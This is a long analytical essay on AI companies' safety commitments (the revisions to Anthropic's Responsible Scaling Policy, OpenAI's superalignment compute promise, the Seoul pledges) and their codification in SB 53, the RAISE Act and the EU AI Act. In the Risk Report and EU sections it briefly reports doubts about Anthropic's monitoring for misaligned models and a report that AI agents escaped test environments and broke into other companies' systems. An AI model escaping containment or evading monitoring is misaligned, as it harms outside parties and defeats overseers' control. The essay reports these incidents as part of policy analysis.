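In 2018, Google saw defying its staff as risky. In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter against military contracts, and Google kept the contracts. Google had pledged not to build weapons, but nothing in its principles now rules that out. The pledge therefore counts as *reversed*, although there is no public record of the company building a weapon since.

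OpenAI also *reversed* a ban on military use, but was less open about the change. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The new version kept the ban on developing weapons but dropped the words about the military. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer, and The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a defense company, on systems that defend against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract for prototypes in "warfighting and enterprise domains."

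### A fifth of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, which was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date."

Those last words made the promise smaller than it sounded, because they fixed the amount at a fifth of the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total capacity tripled every year, that amount would be under 7 percent of the total after one year and about 2 percent after two.

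The team did not get even that, according to about half a dozen people who spoke to Fortune in May 2024. They said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that month, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI has *reversed* the promise without ever announcing it. Outsiders learned of the reversal only because people who knew the numbers left or talked to a reporter.

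### Promises made to governments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. These included promises to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, help people recognize AI-generated content and publicly report their models' abilities and limits. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

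*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

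These scores measure disclosure, and a company might guard its weights well but prefer not to describe how. A customer or regulator could not tell that company from one that did nothing, which is the same verification problem as in the pause game. No company has disowned the commitments, but most were loose enough that no company needed to, so they remain untested.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies, among them Samsung, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Each was to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy" the model at all. This conditional promise to pause, made by all sixteen, is the kind of matching promise that works in the second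 version of the game.

In 2025, METR's list of published safety frameworks reached 12 companies, including ten of the sixteen that first signed the Seoul commitments. xAI met the deadline for publishing a framework with a draft that covered only future models. It promised a final version within three months but took six. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a safety report. Google had published a report weeks after the release, and said it was honoring its commitments.

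The frameworks the companies published were thin. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent. The paper also found that nearly every framework lacked a stated threshold for pausing development, although the companies had promised in Seoul to pause when risks became intolerable.

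### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for instance, combines filters that block dangerous content with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

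In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay new models, or both, whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the corresponding safety level. It also promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the conditions for halting scaling beyond that level. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and nine months later it still described the higher levels as largely undefined.

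The first version of Anthropic's policy already allowed exceptions, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how they widened. A 2023 footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework.

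The table follows the changes through May 2026.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an exit for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exit; full testing every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI that does AI research |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Some insiders, including those working for foreign states, no longer among the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
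| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No promise to pause; a roadmap and Risk Reports instead |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause; clearer AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New wording of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been in effect since July 8 (Anthropic, 2026). The company's board approves each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it does not need the trust's consent.

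Anthropic made several changes just as the old rule was about to matter. In its 2024 compliance review, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that other rounds had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities. The next version of its policy doubled the time allowed between rounds. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. On February 10, 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult." If a model reached that threshold, the policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks after that judgment.

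The company that had to meet the standard also revised it, and the revisions usually suited the company. None of these changes proves bad faith. Rules written in 2023 for chatbots were bound to fit agents badly, and some of the lapses were trivial.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. The old policy required Anthropic to have security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves once its models reached higher levels of ability. The new version makes this a recommendation to the industry instead.

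Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. In that second case, it would match their level of safety before continuing.

The second of these is almost the same as the matching promise in the pause game. The important difference from the old policy is the default. Under version 2, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could lower them if a competitor was reckless, whereas now it starts with looser ones and will raise them if all its competitors are careful. If outsiders could see inside every laboratory, the two rules would often lead to the same result. But the evidence is nearly always unclear, and in that case the old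 rule required Anthropic to hold back, while the new one allows it to go ahead.

In return, Anthropic added two kinds of publication. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which the company grades itself on but says are not "hard commitments." A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must explain how dangerous Anthropic's models are and why the company went ahead with them. Anthropic must say so if the absolute risk is high, even when its own share is small. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being as bad, the board and the trust must approve the report.

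The roadmap has produced results, though its goals vary in difficulty. Anthropic met one in April by *launching* some ambitious security research projects. Another was to find ways around its weapons filters better than all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared its results with those of bounties run from April to September.

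### Was dropping the promise justified?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower studies finished after stronger models had come out. Second, governments had moved toward competitiveness and away from safety rules, so the wider action meant to follow each threshold had not come. Third, one company could not meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible."

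Anthropic claims that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and everyone would be worse off, including people who own no shares in any AI company. If so, its earlier promise to pause was a mistake from the start, and keeping it would have done harm.

The argument is weaker for a company in the lead, which has less to fear from slowing down. Anthropic was arguably in the lead when it made this change, and it conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen." Its promise to delay when it is clearly ahead partly addresses this weakness, but Anthropic decides whether it is clearly ahead.

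Critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had used the old one. The blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast." When someone complained in an online discussion that the conditions for pausing were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, answered that they were very clear and that the critic plainly hadn't read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not claiming they would never move.

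Habryka thinks Anthropic's old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to drop it, but that it should still face consequences for breaking its word. He does not want Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wrote that he had never believed the promise.

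This dispute is about the penalty for breaking a promise, which in the game has to exceed one point. Anthropic benefited from its promise for more than two years because the promise reassured recruits and critics who might otherwise have objected to the company's existence. If Anthropic faces no penalty for withdrawing it, no rational competitor should believe the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin raised the change again in October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary flexibility. Amodei also listed costly safety measures the company had taken, such as strict biological filters.

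Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Without the change, they thought, it could have paused and, by its own account, lost influence, or it could have used the exit, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. They preferred an honest withdrawal with more disclosure to either. They also note that Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards already in place.

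They still worried that the new arrangement puts less pressure on Anthropic, because a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report admitting high risk. They were also concerned that other companies might weaken their frameworks without adding any disclosure, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Their argument that has held up best is that if competition is the reason no company can pause alone, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind everyone. Amodei outlined such a law in November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

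### What the Risk Reports deliver

Anthropic has published two Risk Reports, in February and August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes what changed in the second, which is 186 pages long. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low." It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its weapons filters that it had not noticed before.

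In October METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a public reader would suppose.

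That last finding is the best argument for outside review, because no reader of the published report could have reached it. However, the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The policy requires outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research, so it did not require this one.

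On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new round of pledges in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Closer access led to sharper disagreement between METR and Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid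 helping other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the public cannot check the redacted evidence and must now rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

Five days later Anthropic declared that it had met the policy's threshold for automated research, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the declaration from a filing for the company's stock market launch. Anthropic based the declaration on the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold.

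Under version 2.2, a model at this level would have required Anthropic to build security against state-backed thieves, pause, or use the policy's exit clause. Under the current policy, reaching the threshold triggers outside review and work toward the roadmap's goals. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause less than nine months before it reached the point where that promise might have applied.

Anthropic then partly paused anyway. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN on November 30 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This is close to one half of what it promised in 2023, to delay deployment when safeguards lag. The other half was to stop scaling, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing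 AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Mowshowitz wrote in April that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about the company. On December 5 the pause was five days old, and Anthropic could end it whenever it chose.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is *kept in form only*. It retains its name and the ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic now tells the public more than it did in 2023. But the policy was built around a duty to stop, which now applies in only two situations, and only if Anthropic itself recognizes them.

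### Why the frameworks outlasted the pause

A company benefits from publishing a framework even when no other company does. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Publishing a framework takes some staff time but attracts recruits, and perhaps customers, so a company that publishes alone loses nothing overall and has no reason to stop.

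Frameworks also spread. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of its own. The Seoul summit gave the other companies a deadline that any journalist could check. A promise to pause is much harder to check because it takes effect only when a company declares its own model dangerous. The promise also depended on competitors matching it, and SaferAI's scores show that they mostly copied the framework but left out the threshold for stopping.

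The frameworks lasted partly because they bind companies so little. A company that can rewrite its framework whenever a rule becomes inconvenient has no need to withdraw it. Anthropic, for example, revised its framework eight times in under three years. No company has had a strong reason to stop publishing, so the Seoul commitment to publish is untested, and it may never be tested because California, New York and the European Union have since written versions of the practice into law.

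## Safety practices and compute thresholds copied into law

Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union made safety frameworks, which companies had invented for themselves, a legal duty. To decide which models the duty covers, American lawmakers used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation, which President Biden had set as a stopgap in an executive order. President Trump revoked the order, but the threshold is now in state law and in the leading bill before Congress.

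*Codification* is the writing of an existing practice or number into binding law. It suits legislators, who have little time and small staffs, because someone else has done the drafting and a rule that companies already follow is hard to call unworkable. Large companies have less reason to resist, because compliance costs them little and the law imposes the same cost on competitors who had been skipping the practice. Once the law passes, a company can no longer drop the practice on its own and needs a legislative majority to remove the requirement. California's Senate gave final approval to its framework law, SB 53, by 29 votes to 8 with three absences, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). If the same 40 senators voted on repeal, at least ten of the 29 would have to change sides, and the Assembly and the governor would also have to agree.

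### The framework becomes a duty

California passed a frontier AI safety law on its second attempt. The first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29 and asked a group of experts for a report. That report, led by Bommasani and colleagues, emphasized transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts how State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then added the report's ideas to SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53.

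In SB 53, the California legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). It made the practice mandatory because some developers reported too little.

SB 53 applies in full to a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue over $500 million, counting its affiliates. The company must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the relevant authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. The fine for each violation is up to $1 million,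 which is less than 18 hours' revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

SB 53 lists the topics a developer's safety framework must cover but lets the developer choose the level of safety. A developer has to describe its thresholds and how it applies safeguards, but it has no duty to stop if the safeguards fall short. It can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change. Anthropic had by then published a separate document to comply with the law, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

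SB 53 can penalize a company for breaking its own safety framework, so precise promises create legal risk. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model could also act on its own for long periods, that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had complied. Whoever was right, the dispute gives companies a reason to write their next frameworks more loosely. The law partly counters this by banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

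New York's RAISE Act started out tougher than SB 53. The bill as introduced covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made from them by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to changes that removed the prohibition and brought it close to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gave oversight to a new office in its financial regulator. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026.

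The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and others. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but they must then show that they meet the duties another way.

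Under the code, signatories set their own risk tiers and commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code kept this from the Seoul commitments, while the American laws left it out. Signatories must explain their reasoning to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model.

| | Seoul commitments (2024) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
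| Who is covered | Sixteen companies that signed | Developers above 10^26 operations, most fully if revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same as California | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission selects |
| Framework | Publish | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Give to the AI Office, and publish a summary where needed |
| Duty to hold back a model that is too risky | Yes | No | No | Yes, for companies that signed the code |
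| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Writing these practices into law therefore protected the part of the promise that companies were already keeping. A large American developer that stopped publishing a safety framework would now break California law, but no American law prohibits a developer from removing its conditions for pausing. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 had no such conditions.

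### A stopgap that outlived its order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, he required companies to tell the government about their plans, security measures and safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. He also instructed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, and the 10^26 threshold applied only until the department did so. Outside researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest known model at the time, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. No company had to report a finished model when the order was signed, so there was little reason to contest the number.

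The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In the terms of the toy calculation for charters, an executive order has one veto holder, the president, and an election can replace the president with an opponent.

By then the threshold of 10^26 operations had spread to other bills. Wiener had put it in SB 1047 in February 2024, about three months after the order. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced in the US Senate late that year, used it too and copied the order's definition of a large computing cluster, including the 10^20 operations a second and the network speed of 100 gigabits a second. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal, the senators who had questioned Meta about LLaMA, chose the same threshold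 for a bill under which the Energy Department would test advanced models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the threshold as "set deliberately high."

| Text | Date | What 10^26 operations would trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Safety protocol, audits, ability to shut down | Vetoed |
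| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | 2024 | Federal oversight | Not enacted |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Transparency reports and, for large companies, a framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Much the same | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Framework, audits | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Framework, audits, emergency orders | Before Congress |

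Legislators could easily choose a different number, but they have copied 10^26. Anyone who proposes 5 × 10^25, for example, has to justify departing from the number in other bills. Companies also prefer to check one threshold. SB 53 encourages uniformity by requiring California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions, to align them with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

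The federal duty to report was *reversed* when Trump revoked the executive order that imposed it. The order's compute threshold is *entrenched*, because it outlasted both the revocation and the veto of SB 1047, and both parties now use it.

### Europe's lower number

The EU arrived at its threshold of 10^25 operations differently. The European Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, which few people outside research laboratories had used. After ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament demanded such rules, while France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators compromised in December, five weeks after Biden's order, by putting stricter duties on the top tier only. The Commission explained that 10^25 would capture the most advanced models, GPT-4 and probably Google's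 Gemini. The EU wanted to regulate the current generation of models, whereas the White House had set its threshold above every existing model because it wanted to be notified about the next generation.

Under the Act, a model above the EU threshold is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that trigger stricter duties. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that the presumption is wrong. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as how many businesses use it.

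### Counting operations

An operation is one addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate the total for a training run in advance:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) in the training text, two to read the token and four to adjust the model afterward. Llama 3.1's largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That total is above the EU threshold and below the American one.

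A training run of 10^26 operations would take a cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, about 116 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is realistic. At that rate, the run would use about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take the same cluster less than 12 days and cost about $14 million.

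By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that outside researchers widely estimated to be above 10^26, and only a handful of others had passed that level by that summer. Both counts are higher now, but outsiders can't give exact totals because the leading companies rarely disclose how much computation they use. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the American one.

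A fixed compute threshold is a case of what Mahoney and Thelen call drift, because its effect changes as computing gets cheaper. In 2023 a developer needed the backing of a giant company to reach 10^26 operations. If the price of computation halves about every two years, a run that costs $140 million today will cost about $35 million in 2030, and mid-sized firms will be training at that scale. The revenue test in SB 53 limits the effect, since a developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents.

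### What the number misses

Sara Hooker, who described the hardware lottery, also wrote the best-known criticism of these rules. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less training compute. Newsom objected on similar grounds when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that focusing on the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security."

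DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest example. Its base model has 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. By the formula above, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The further training that turned the base model into R1 added comparatively little. Yet R1 was only about four months behind the best closed models. DeepSeek also used R1's reasoning to improve a Llama model, which took only a tiny fraction of Llama's original computation. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total, but not the computation used to train another model whose outputs it learned from. New York's distillation clause was meant to close that gap.

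Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it, and that computation is not part of training. Some harms, such as fake sexual images of real people, hardly depend on computation.

Defenders of the thresholds mostly accept these points and reply that the number is only a filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that computation should determine which models get a closer look, and that tests of the model itself should determine which safeguards it needs. Computation is useful for this because developers know before training whether a model will qualify, records of chip use are fairly hard to fake, and the threshold excludes nearly every business that uses AI. Tests of dangerous abilities can't give developers that advance notice, because the model has to exist first. Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar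 view in their report for California, but recommended combining computation with other measures.

That reply works against the complaint that small models can be harmful, since other laws can deal with fake images. It is weaker against R1, a general-purpose model of the kind the filter is supposed to find. Defenders can still answer that lawmakers can update the threshold, but it isn't obvious whether it should rise or fall. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024 from a decade of language models. A level of ability that took 10^26 operations at the end of 2023 would then take about 4.4 × 10^24 three years later, so a threshold meant to catch that ability would have to fall 23-fold. Meanwhile, if the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold meant to single out the few companies at the frontier would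 have to rise 64-fold. Lowering the threshold fits the fear that a fixed ability, such as help with a biological weapon, is dangerous whoever has it, while raising it fits the fear that new and untested abilities will appear in the largest models.

The update clauses differ in who can change the thresholds and in which direction. SB 1047 would have let a state agency redefine the covered models by regulation every year, according to the digest on LegiPlex. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations, starting by January 1, 2027. Its goal is to keep the definition at the frontier, so any number it recommends will probably be higher. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under the FRONTIER Act, whose text the U.S. House of Representatives printed in July 2026, a new Commerce Department official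 would review the thresholds every two years and could only raise them. The same clause requires the official to consider more efficient algorithms, which are the main reason someone might want to lower the thresholds.

### Europe reopens its Act

The EU's 10^25 threshold and the duties attached to it stayed the same when lawmakers reopened the AI Act and changed other parts of it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, such as Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, including for the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission refused and let those rules take effect that August. In November it proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built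 into regulated products such as machinery.

The postponed rules would have applied to thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers, and the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. The rules for top-tier models affected perhaps a dozen or two developers, most of which had already written a framework. Lawmakers had an existing practice to copy for top-tier models but not for the postponed rules, which is probably a large part of why the top-tier deadline held.

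Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine its developer. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to 3 percent of it, or $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The threshold is *entrenched* in the text of the law, but enforcement is only four months old and the Commission has yet to fine anyone under these rules.

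### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override a US state law, a weakness that EU regulations lack. SB 53 includes a clause that withdraws the act wherever federal law preempts it. Opponents of state AI laws have tried since 2025 to get Congress to use this power. In May of that year, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to put a similar ban in the annual defense bill.

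The White House then tried to act without Congress. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes Trump's demand in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes. On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Legislative recommendations followed in March 2026 that would bar states from regulating AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon," as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

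Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers these moves from the perspective of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which argues that no president or agency can cancel a state law. No court had settled the question by the end of November.

Federal pressure has worked where a state had little support for its own rule. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. Businesses fought it from the start, and Governor Jared Polis had doubts even when he signed it. xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in court, and on May 14, 2026, before any ruling, Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people. In Utah, a bill on frontier models died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter,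 according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator.

The federal government left SB 53 and the RAISE Act unchanged that same year. The companies that SB 53 regulates had little reason to oppose it, and Anthropic had endorsed it before it passed. The Colorado act, like the EU's high-risk rules, imposed unfamiliar work on many businesses. These are only a few cases, and California is richer and harder to intimidate than Colorado or Utah. SB 53 is *entrenched* for now because it has survived a year of federal hostility, but a single act of Congress could still override it.

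Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have come closest to writing a federal framework. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping override of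 state laws would make it do more harm than good.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the three state frontier laws as the target in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

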